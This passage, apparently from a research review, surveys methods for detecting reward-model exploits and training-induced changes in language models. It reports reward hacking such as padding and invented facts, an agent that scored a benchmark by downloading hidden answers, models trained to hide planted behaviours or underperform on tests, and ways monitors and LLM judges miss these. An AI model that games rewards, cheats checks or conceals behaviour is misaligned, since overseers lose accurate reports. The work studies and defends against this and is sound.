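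The strangest example was putting three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led the proposer to suggest spelling errors. Spelling errors lowered the score, and so did repeated words, the next variation, but extra spacing raised it. On new prompts about politics, triple spaces added 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version 2% of the time. The effect ranged from +2.4 points on conspiracy theories to −3.7 on workplace emails. It averaged only 0.07 points over all 20 topics, so a search that pooled the topics would probably have missed it.

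A more worrying result involved questions about events that never happened. Adding specific, subtly false details to an answer raised its score by 2.52 points on average. By the preference formula, that gap means a 93% chance that a rater picks the answer with the false details, but the judge picked it 16% of the time.

Some of the other findings are less secure. The comparisons use one rewrite, so they could contain the error that RATE corrects. Using three rewriters helps, but they could share a habit such as tidying prose. Also, many of the printed originals are one-line refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and a reward model might favour almost any addition to those. One of the ten confirmed biases is advising a believer in a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. The judge disliked this, but some people would consider it good advice.

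Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds help. With 320 candidate features in each case, five rounds of four variations did best, followed by three rounds of eight, and testing all the candidates in a single round did worst. This evidence is only suggestive, because they ran each version once and only 6 of the 20 topics yielded any features that passed the final checks.

To measure recall, they added an artificial bias to a reward model's scores and checked whether step 2 proposed it. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the bias. Success depended more on how common the feature was in the sampled answers, and step 2 did best when many answers had the feature and many did not. They repeated each setting only ten times, and a script could detect all three planted features (opening with a word like "Certainly", section headings and lists).

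*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li et al., 2026) describes ARGO, OpenAI's method for finding a whole set of grading criteria at once. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. A separate judge applies each rubric to pairs of outputs, and the language model gets a higher reward the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.

They tried this on two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model describes concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" are present, and favors accepting the user's premise in a confident tone. The experts' rubric penalizes invented specifics and long lists of options. The two groups also saw different prompts and outputs, so the raters'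 preferences don't explain all of the difference. A third reward model, for web page design, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

For the ordinary users' model, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in those choices. But a rubric can predict the reward model's choices without identifying the features that affect its scores. If good answers often contain lists, a criterion about lists will make the rubric more accurate even if adding a list to an answer doesn't change its score. Sodhi and colleagues did not test for this by editing outputs, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably removing a criterion from the rubric would change a policy trained on it.

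*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to train the explainer itself. The explainer receives two outputs to the same prompt, labelled with which one scored higher, and writes statements such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A rewriter then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring output and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A statement passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Requiring both changes gives some protection against a rewriter that also tidies the text, because tidying would tend to raise the score both times. The explainer is then trained on pairs of passing and failing statements to favour the kind that pass.

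On 300 new pairs scored by FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's statements passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 32.3% for the same explainer before it learned from the edits. With two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%.

A statement can pass the test and still name the wrong cause. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring answer is confused and says that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly". To make it answer directly, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, which raised its score by 2.7 points. In the higher-scoring answer, the rewriter only moved the same fact to the end, which lowered its score by 1.3 points. The first edit made the answer clearer as well as more direct, which may be why it changed the score more.

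From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues listed six suspected exploits, including padding, repeating the user's own details and adding precise-looking confidence ranges. A language model helped decide which features were irrelevant to quality, and people never rated the edits, so it is an assumption that the reward model scored these features too highly. They then retrained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer had one of the six features. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so about 2.5 points of the gain can be attributed to the discovered features.

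### What a trained policy adds

Direct search tests causes from the start, but only for features that appear in the sampled outputs or that a language model introduces when varying them. A policy in training isn't limited to those features, because it tries a vast number of outputs and moves toward whatever scores well. This is how the 2020 summarization policy learned to write "pls halp". A trained policy's outputs also show which of the reward model's flaws matter in practice. None of the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled had triple spaces, and they acknowledge that a policy might never learn some of the biases they found.

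The drawback is that a policy's changes mix exploits with improvements and drift, and one run exposes only the exploits its base policy can reach. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method that needs no list of features. A model trained on human preferences proposes likely next words for a good answer, and the method favors those the reward model scores low. This should produce good answers with low scores, or bad answers with high scores if both parts are reversed. The method found underrated good answers that prompting with a list of features had missed, but it had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad ones. It produces only examples, so a describer would still have to say what they have in common.

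*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) combines the two routes in a tool called Obj-Disco. A language model reads outputs from several checkpoints of one reward-training run and proposes what is changing. The tool keeps the proposed objective that best helps to predict the reward, then repeats the process on prompts where the prediction is still poor. It also checks that several judges agree on each objective's scores and that the scores follow a regular trend during training.

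Chen and colleagues tested the resulting list by training a new policy on the listed objectives alone and scoring its outputs with the original reward model. The new policy's average score was consistently over 90% of the original policy's. That percentage is hard to interpret because a reward scale has no natural zero. If the base policy averages 2 points, the original trained policy 4 and the new one 3.6, the new policy gets 90%. Adding ten points to every score would raise that to 97%, and even the base policy would get 86%.

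Human comparisons are more informative. People saw an output from the original trained policy and chose the most similar of four other outputs. They chose the output of the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the policy trained on a list from a single prompt and 20.6% for the base policy. The list therefore captures some, but far from all, of what the original policy learned from the reward.

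In a case study with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco listed a harmful objective, such as growing permissiveness about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. A single prompt never produced one, and a fixed list of 15 objectives written by people identified one in 44.1% of trials. Obj-Disco found a harmful objective in three of four trials when it was given all the checkpoints, but in only one of four when it was given just the base policy and the final checkpoint. Four trials are very few, but the result suggests that intermediate checkpoints are worth keeping.

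Obj-Disco selects objectives because they predict the reward, so each one still needs an edit test. Combining that test with a comparison of policies and with human ratings narrows down what a difference is:

| More common after training? | Does adding it raise the score? | Do people value it as much? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Improvement |
| Yes | Yes | No | Exploit |
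| Yes | No | Either | Drift, or a habit learned on other prompts |
| No | Yes | No | A flaw that this policy has not exploited |

The edits have to be tested with the reward and the kinds of prompt used in the training run. Mentions of goblins spread to prompts where the reward that caused them was never applied, so testing only the rewards used on those prompts could have missed the cause.

Even answers of "yes, yes, no" mean only that the reward could have caused the change. To establish that it did, a developer would have to remove the excess reward for the feature, retrain from the same base policy and see whether the feature still spreads. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, but it also filtered the creature words out of its training data, so a decline in those words in later models could not show how much the reward had contributed.

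## What do the describer and the reward model both miss?

A describer uses language models to propose hypotheses, judge them and edit outputs for rescoring, and the reward model is usually a language model too. If all of these models learned from similar text, they may miss the same flaws. The describer could then overlook a flaw that the reward model fails to penalize, and the judge might not catch it either.

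### Values from pretraining

Reward models take on preferences from the models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For reward models built on Google's Gemma, an average of five of the ten top-scoring answers were about relationships, such as "love" and "harmony", and none were about individual freedom or success. For those built on Meta's Llama, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about individual freedom or success, with "freedom" among the favourites.

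Before instruction training, the underlying models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words. The split persisted in new reward models trained on both bases with identical preference data and settings.

One-word answers are very different from a chatbot's usual output. Still, if a Gemma-based reward model pushed a policy toward talk of love and harmony, a Gemma-based describer might treat the change as unremarkable and not report it. Christian and colleagues did not test describers.

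### How much is a second check worth?

Suppose two checks each go wrong in a share p of cases, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both go wrong on the same case is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p = 8%, the value of the second check depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of one check's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 92% |
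| 0.07 | 1.2% | 86% |
| 0.21 | 2.2% | 73% |
| 0.56 | 4.8% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% |

The three middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). They had language models choose the better of two answers from the RewardBench benchmark, which supplies the correct choice. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average error correlation of 0.21. According to the design-effect formula, these ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

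The strongest models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

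Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys. If 3% of the answers in a key were wrong, accurate judges would nearly all be marked wrong on those items. Two judges with measured error rates of 8% would then show a correlation of about 0.36 even if they shared no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation for their ten small judges, but those judges make so many real errors that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Neither study compared a reward model with a describer, so 0.56 is only a rough guide to how much their errors overlap.

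### A preference for familiar text

Judges also tend to favour text like their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared judges from four model families on the same answers, none of them written by the judges. On average, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. The effect shrank by 61% after the team accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

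The preference can extend beyond a judge's own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no same-family preference for any of three models after adjusting for human scores.

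A base policy and its trained version belong to the same model family, so a judge's preference for a particular family should largely cancel when it compares them. A preference for predictable text may not cancel, because training could make the policy's outputs easier for language models to predict. The reward model and the judge could then both favour the change even if the outputs are no better.

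### Noticing a difference without judging it

A describer has an easier job than a reward model because it doesn't have to decide which output is better. Even if it favors padding as much as the reward model does, it can still report that answers have become longer. A preference that the two models share therefore matters less than a difference that neither detects.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In that study, a language model comparing outputs named surface features that accompanied another language model's mistakes.

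But noticing a difference is only the start, and a finding can get lost at four points. Suppose a trained policy has begun to invent dates:

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer doesn't notice | It takes the invented dates for real ones | Ask it directly whether the dates in one set are less accurate |
| It notices but doesn't report | It lists ten other changes and leaves out the dates | Ask the same question, which it should now answer correctly |
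| It reports in flattering words | It calls the answers "more thorough" | Read the examples behind the phrase |
| The judge doesn't confirm | It finds both sets equally accurate, so the system drops a correct hypothesis | Have people look up the facts in a sample |

Shared perception causes the failures to notice and confirm exploits, while shared taste mainly affects what the proposer reports and how it words its reports. If noticing, reporting, wording and confirming each work 80% of the time, all four succeed for only 41% of real exploits.

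VibeCheck did not report that GPT-3.5 made up facts. It may not have detected them, or it may have detected them and left them out. The plain describer built by Kempf and colleagues did report invented facts in the fine-tuned Gemma model's outputs, so describers don't always miss them.

### Invented details that look like an improvement

Wong and colleagues provide a realistic example of the dates problem. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. One language model extracted the factual claims from each paragraph, and another checked them against the first part of the person's Wikipedia page. The reward combined three scores from 0 to 1:

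- Detail was the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1.
- Correctness was the share of claims that the Wikipedia text supported.
- Quality was a rating from a third language model, which did not see the Wikipedia text.

A further term penalized very simple prose. In some runs the three scores had equal weight, and in others detail counted double. The results are averages over ten runs of each kind:

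| Score | Before training | Equal weights | Detail counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

A detail score of 0.30 corresponds to about 4.5 claims per biography, and 0.96 to at least 14. Multiplying these counts by the correctness scores suggests that supported claims rose only from about 1 to 1.6 per biography, while unsupported ones rose from about 3.5 to 13. The model filled its paragraphs with exact dates, award years and lists of made-up examples. Some unsupported claims may be true, because the checker was given only a shortened page.

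The quality judge had instructions to consider both accuracy and depth. Its average rating fell by less than one point on a ten-point scale, even though the share of supported claims halved.

Wong and colleagues did not run a describer on these biographies. A describer that couldn't check facts might well report that the trained model "gives more detailed biographies, with specific dates and names". That hypothesis would be true, including on held-out prompts, and an edit test would probably confirm that added details raise the score. If human raters also preferred the detailed versions without looking anything up, the classification in the previous section would label the change an improvement.

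A strong describer would recognize some of the errors because the subjects are famous. It would be less likely to catch errors about obscure people, because the describer and the judge might both have no information about them. The experiment also used a hand-built reward with a deliberate flaw, so it shows how an exploit can look like an improvement, but not how often a learned reward model and a describer miss the same exploit.

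### Traits hidden in number sequences

Some differences are present in the text, but readers can't see them. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers alone, and the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

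Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, in theory, the numbers are enough to identify the teacher's instruction. Let s* be that instruction and s any other candidate. The original model's average error in predicting the teacher's numbers under instruction s is

L(s) = constant + average of KL( p(y|x,s*) ‖ p(y|x,s) )

The KL divergence is zero when s is the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise, so the true instruction predicts the data best.

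The animal is hard to identify by reading the numbers. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the numbers and had it propose instructions over many rounds, with feedback on how well each one predicted the data. It named the right animal in none of 20 attempts, and one of its guesses described a "strict numeric puzzle solver" instead.

Their own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It searches for numerical inputs that help the original model predict the data when used in place of an instruction. It then has the same model put those inputs into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. SALVE needs access to the model's internals, which an ordinary describer doesn't have.

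*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms that the effect is real, but its size depended on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, showed essentially no effect. The hidden signal also seems specific to a model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the signal carried over between two versions of OLMo 3, but not between models from different families. A describer from another family may therefore have little chance of reading it.

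For a describer, though, this is mostly a problem of choosing prompts. It can ask the student for its favourite animal instead of decoding the numbers. Even then, some traits may not show up. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on numbers as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. The generator drew the students' favourite animals more often, but some traits never appeared in the images. The team could still identify those traits from the students' weights.

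Subliminal learning may also make habits harder to remove. Text written by a model with the goblin habit could still pass the habit on to a model trained on that text, even with the goblin words filtered out.

### When the transcript leaves out the evidence

An AI agent's output may not show how the agent produced it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes a task in which agents group billing records by customer. One agent worked out the groups from the records, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and submitted those. Both got the same score, and the submitted file does not record which method the agent used.

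A full transcript shows more of the process, but it can omit facts such as which files the scoring program actually used. For a sample of runs, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, transcript and score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three tries, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

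Their own system also records events in the software that runs the test. It gave a verdict in 87.5% of cases and was right in 96% of those. The team chose the tasks for this test because they required such records, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The language model also judged runs one at a time. A describer comparing two policies might have done better, but no describer can report a fact that is missing from its input.

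### What might help

Using a describer from another company may not help much. In the RewardBench test, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and the typed decision models mentioned earlier.

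Adding a weaker model looks more promising. The small open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time, but mostly on different items from the frontier judges. If a weaker judge has an error rate of 34%, a stronger one has 8%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.07, the weaker judge would catch 55% of the stronger one's errors, compared with 40% for a second frontier judge. It would also dispute about a third of the stronger judge's correct verdicts. Those mistaken disputes would be a serious problem for a judge but not for an extra proposer, because later tests can discard false hypotheses. Hossain and colleagues tested only judges, so this use remains untried.

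Neutral wording could prevent flattering descriptions. The describer could be instructed to name features that someone can point to or count, such as "gives more dates and names per 100 words" instead of "more thorough". There is no direct evidence that this works. The suspected exploits listed by He and colleagues include "redundant elaboration" and "polished or prestigious language", so unflattering descriptions of rewarded features are at least possible. However, neutral wording can go too far if it removes judgments worth keeping, such as "gives harmful advice".

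There is better support for hiding which policy is which. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients chosen by themselves or by other models. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had chosen it. A describer that knows which outputs came after reward training might similarly report the changes it expects, such as flattery. Calling the policies A and B avoids this and has no drawback.

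Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't stop a judge from responding to its style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked eight unlabelled answers to each of 620 medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked those same answers. Revealing the names reduced this gap by 0.09 places. In the blind part of the study by Chae and colleagues, where there was no written style to recognize, self-preference disappeared once the team accounted for quality and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.

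Fact-checking tools address the biography problem. In a sample of 25 biographies, people agreed with 88.5% of the claim checker's verdicts. With such a tool, the description can change from "more detailed" to "adds details that the reference does not support". The checker can still be biased against a policy that mentions more obscure facts, because a short reference page will leave out more of that policy's true claims.

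Simple statistics have no taste to share with a reward model. Wong and colleagues computed a standard reading-grade score for each biography:

grade = 0.39 · (words per sentence) + 11.8 · (syllables per word) − 15.59

At 1.6 syllables per word, 20-word sentences give a grade of 11 and 60-word sentences a grade of 27. During the exploit, grades of 25 to 30 or more were common. The reward penalized prose below grade 15, which explains some of the increase, but that term did not reward grades above 15. A formula like this can't detect wrong dates, but grades this high would be a good reason to check a few.

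## Does looking inside the model reveal more than reading its outputs?

A developer who trains a policy can compare its outputs with those of the base policy, and can also compare the two policies' weights, activations and probabilities for every possible next token. The additional comparisons might reveal behaviour that is too rare to appear in a sample of outputs, or that the trained policy has learned not to disclose.

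So far, looking inside the model has sometimes revealed more than reading its outputs. Internal methods have done best on models that researchers fine-tuned on one narrow subject, which probably makes the change unusually easy to find. On the largest shared test, the best internal method did about as well as the best prompting method. There is less evidence on models trained on preferences or rewards, and it is harder to interpret.

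### Token probabilities

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. A token that training has made a hundred times likelier may still never appear in a sample, but its logit will have risen. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits directly. Neither model writes anything. Both read the same web text, and the tool then works as follows:

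1. At each position, it subtracts the base model's logit for every token v from the fine-tuned model's: Δ(v) = ℓ₁(v) − ℓ₀(v).
2. It keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases at that position.
3. It counts how often each token makes the list across 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text.
4. It returns the tokens with the highest counts.

One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes. On randomly chosen web pages, its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's at 29,862 of 30,000 positions. The average increase was 2.94, which multiplies the odds of "cake" relative to a token with an unchanged logit by about 19. The method also returned "cats", "kitten" and "furry" for a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

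The result is a list of words, so a person or a language model still has to turn it into a hypothesis. The method also needs both models' token probabilities. The policy's developer has these, but a commercial service may give an outside auditor probabilities for only the top few tokens at each step.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* addresses behaviour that standard evaluations miss because it appears only occasionally. The technique adds a multiple α of the difference to the fine-tuned model's logits and samples from the result:

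ℓ(v) = ℓ₁(v) + α · [ℓ₁(v) − ℓ₀(v)]

For a reward-trained policy, this has a useful interpretation. Amplifying the difference on whole outputs applies the optimal policy's factor of exp(r/β) another α times, apart from a normalizing constant:

π₀ · exp(r/β) · [exp(r/β)]^α = π₀ · exp((1 + α) · r/β)

This is the policy that training would have produced if β had been divided by 1 + α. Amplification can therefore preview heavier optimization with little compute. The earlier feature that rose from 0.1% to 0.7% of outputs with δ = 1 and β = 0.5 would appear in about 5% of outputs at α = 1 and 29% at α = 2, where anyone reading samples would notice it.

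Like the odds rule, this is only a rough guide in practice, partly because the technique amplifies one token at a time instead of whole outputs. Kocher and colleagues also note that a rare behaviour may need an α so large that the text stops making sense. Amplified samples exaggerate everything, so measuring how often the behaviour occurs requires samples from the real policy.

### Activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to compare the two models' activations. The method runs both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, it subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a layer halfway through the network, then averages the differences over all the texts.

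To interpret the average, researchers can convert it into the tokens it most resembles, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning instilled. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the multiple added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by talking about tripling the risk to make returns.

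An agent based on GPT-5 received these readings and could also question both models. Across 33 model organisms, it did more than twice as well as agents that could only ask questions at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The paper presents this as both a success and a warning. The traces are clear because all the training examples share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removes them, so ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, may leave much weaker traces. Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on small models trained on text about baking cakes, some of them with up to twice as much ordinary text mixed in. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every proportion of ordinary text, and agents that used those tokens scored higher.

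An average can also hide changes that appear only in some contexts. A *crosscoder* tries to separate them. It is a kind of SAE that reads both models' activations for the same text and describes them with one shared list of features. Feature k has a single strength aₖ, but a separate direction for rebuilding each model's activations:

ĥ₀ = Σ aₖ · d₀ₖ  and  ĥ₁ = Σ aₖ · d₁ₖ

This leaves out constant offsets. If d₀ₖ has length zero, the base model apparently never uses feature k, so fine-tuning seems to have added it.

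*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that this reasoning often fails. A crosscoder trained on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B found thousands of apparently new features, but most of them were present in both models at different strengths. The cause was the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep few features active. In a simplified example, suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and each unit of length costs 0.4. The best length d for the chat model minimizes

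(1.0 − d)² + 0.4 · d

which gives d = 0.8. For the base model, the same calculation with 0.15 gives a negative number, so the crosscoder settles for zero. A feature that the base model really has then looks brand new.

Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features removed the false ones. The remaining new features made more sense and included refusals, questions about the model's own experiences, and cases where the user had said something untrue.

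The same researchers then tried a simpler method, training an ordinary SAE on the difference h₁ − h₀. To compare it with the crosscoder, they ran the base model's activations through the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the changes captured by the difference SAE closed 88% of that gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder missed also closed 60%, so the crosscoder was leaving out a lot that affects behaviour.

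The post opens with the question of whether comparisons like these could have caught the flattering GPT-4o update. Its experiments can't answer that, because turning a pretrained model into a chatbot is a far bigger change than updating an existing chatbot. Closing 88% of the gap also doesn't mean anyone can explain 88% of the change, because the features still need labels, which a language model usually writes.

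### Models changed by preferences and rewards

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders on a more relevant pair. They compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version further trained by SimPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. After sorting the features that distinguished the two models into categories, they reported these changes:

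| Category of feature | Change after SimPO |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | +151.7% |
| Handling several languages | +43.8% |
| Safety | +32.8% |
| Referring to itself as a model | −44.1% |
| Managing hallucination | −68.5% |

The last row is the most interesting for anyone worried about exploits, because a describer that cannot check facts might miss such a change. But the percentages concern features inside the model, not how often it makes things up, and "managing hallucination" is an interpretation of what some of those features do. The finding is a good reason to fact-check the two models' answers, which would be necessary to show that accuracy had suffered.

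Tracking features through a training run is also difficult if researchers train a separate SAE for each checkpoint, because feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training one SAE on activations pooled from the base model and every checkpoint. They then measure a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

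As Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems, most of the drift was in about ten features and in the last layers. The largest drift at layer 27 was 0.060, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that shrank responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps.

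To test whether these features caused the change in behaviour, Du and colleagues took the ones that were growing and added them to the original model's activations without further training. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and came in the required wrapper.

| | Original model | After training | Original with features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly correct | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
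| Uses the wrapper | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

The paper's summary gives the recovered share of the gain as around 80%, but in this test the added features recovered slightly more than all of it. When the graders ignored the wrapper, accuracy changed much less, because early training had mainly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader could read. The answers themselves improved later, with accuracy ignoring the wrapper rising from 30.0% to 40.8% over a longer run of 2,000 steps.

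The reward here came from checking answers to mathematics problems, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The early pattern still resembles overoptimization, because the measured score rose much faster than the underlying ability. An output-based tool could have found this too, since a one-line script can count wrappers. The internal method added evidence about the mechanism, because changing a handful of features was enough to reproduce the effect.

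A related test fits the odds rule. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that another Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each one at least once in 64 tries, so training had made existing solutions more likely instead of creating them.

### Weights

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives one large matrix of differences, ΔW, for each part of the network. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

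ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Truncation* adds only the first and largest piece to the base model, in the hope that this piece contains the main behaviour and the smaller ones contain the effects of any training to conceal it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests truncation on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but little better than ordinary questioning on models that had learned from example conversations. The paper also tests *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies logit differences much as Goodfire's technique does, and reports that it matched truncation. Adversarial decoding can also work without the base model, by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

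Each AuditBench model has a single planted behaviour, which suits a method that keeps only the largest piece. But reward training tends to change length, formatting and tone together, and there is no reason to expect the largest piece to contain a subtle exploit.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, get sentences out of the weights more directly, by training the model to describe its own changes. Their method, *diff interpretation tuning*, has three steps:

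1. Fine-tune many copies of a model, M₁ to Mₙ, each with a known change yᵢ.
2. Train one small add-on, A, that makes every copy answer a question q about its change correctly. The training minimizes the average of −log P(yᵢ | q) over the copies, with A attached to each.
3. Attach A to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it the same question.

In their main test, each copy mentioned a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the add-on on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored each guess at the topic from 1 to 5. Asking the copies directly scored 1.21, asking them 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, and using the add-on scored 4.76. The add-on did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not used in its training.

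The method transferred poorly between tasks. An add-on trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the method with larger models and much more varied planted behaviours, and added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones.

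This kind of access can reveal changes that no sample of ordinary prompts would. In one of their tests, nine models complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted, and behaved normally otherwise. With the adapter attached, a system that summarized the models' answers identified the loss of safeguards at least once for seven of the nine, and in 57.8% of attempts overall, but it never mentioned the encryption.

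The adapter also gives false positives. When attached to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, it reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but it also did so in 15.8% of answers from models with other faults. It can report old behaviours too. When the model on which the team trained the adapter already had a behaviour, the adapter still reported it in 8% to 10% of answers. Anyone comparing two policies with an adapter should therefore attach it to the base policy too and discard whatever it reports for both.

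A different method tests for a suspected behaviour through further training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a model to show the behaviour while updating only 3% to 25% of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour starts showing it more readily than one that does not, which distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Updating too many parameters makes this difference disappear. Because the method requires a suspected behaviour, it would be more useful for checking a describer's hypotheses than for proposing them.

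### The same models from outside and inside

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of internal and external tools. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour was planted through either conversations or documents, and one of two methods was then used to train the model not to confess it.

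An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Extra tool | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
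| Forcing the start of an answer, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations toward honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

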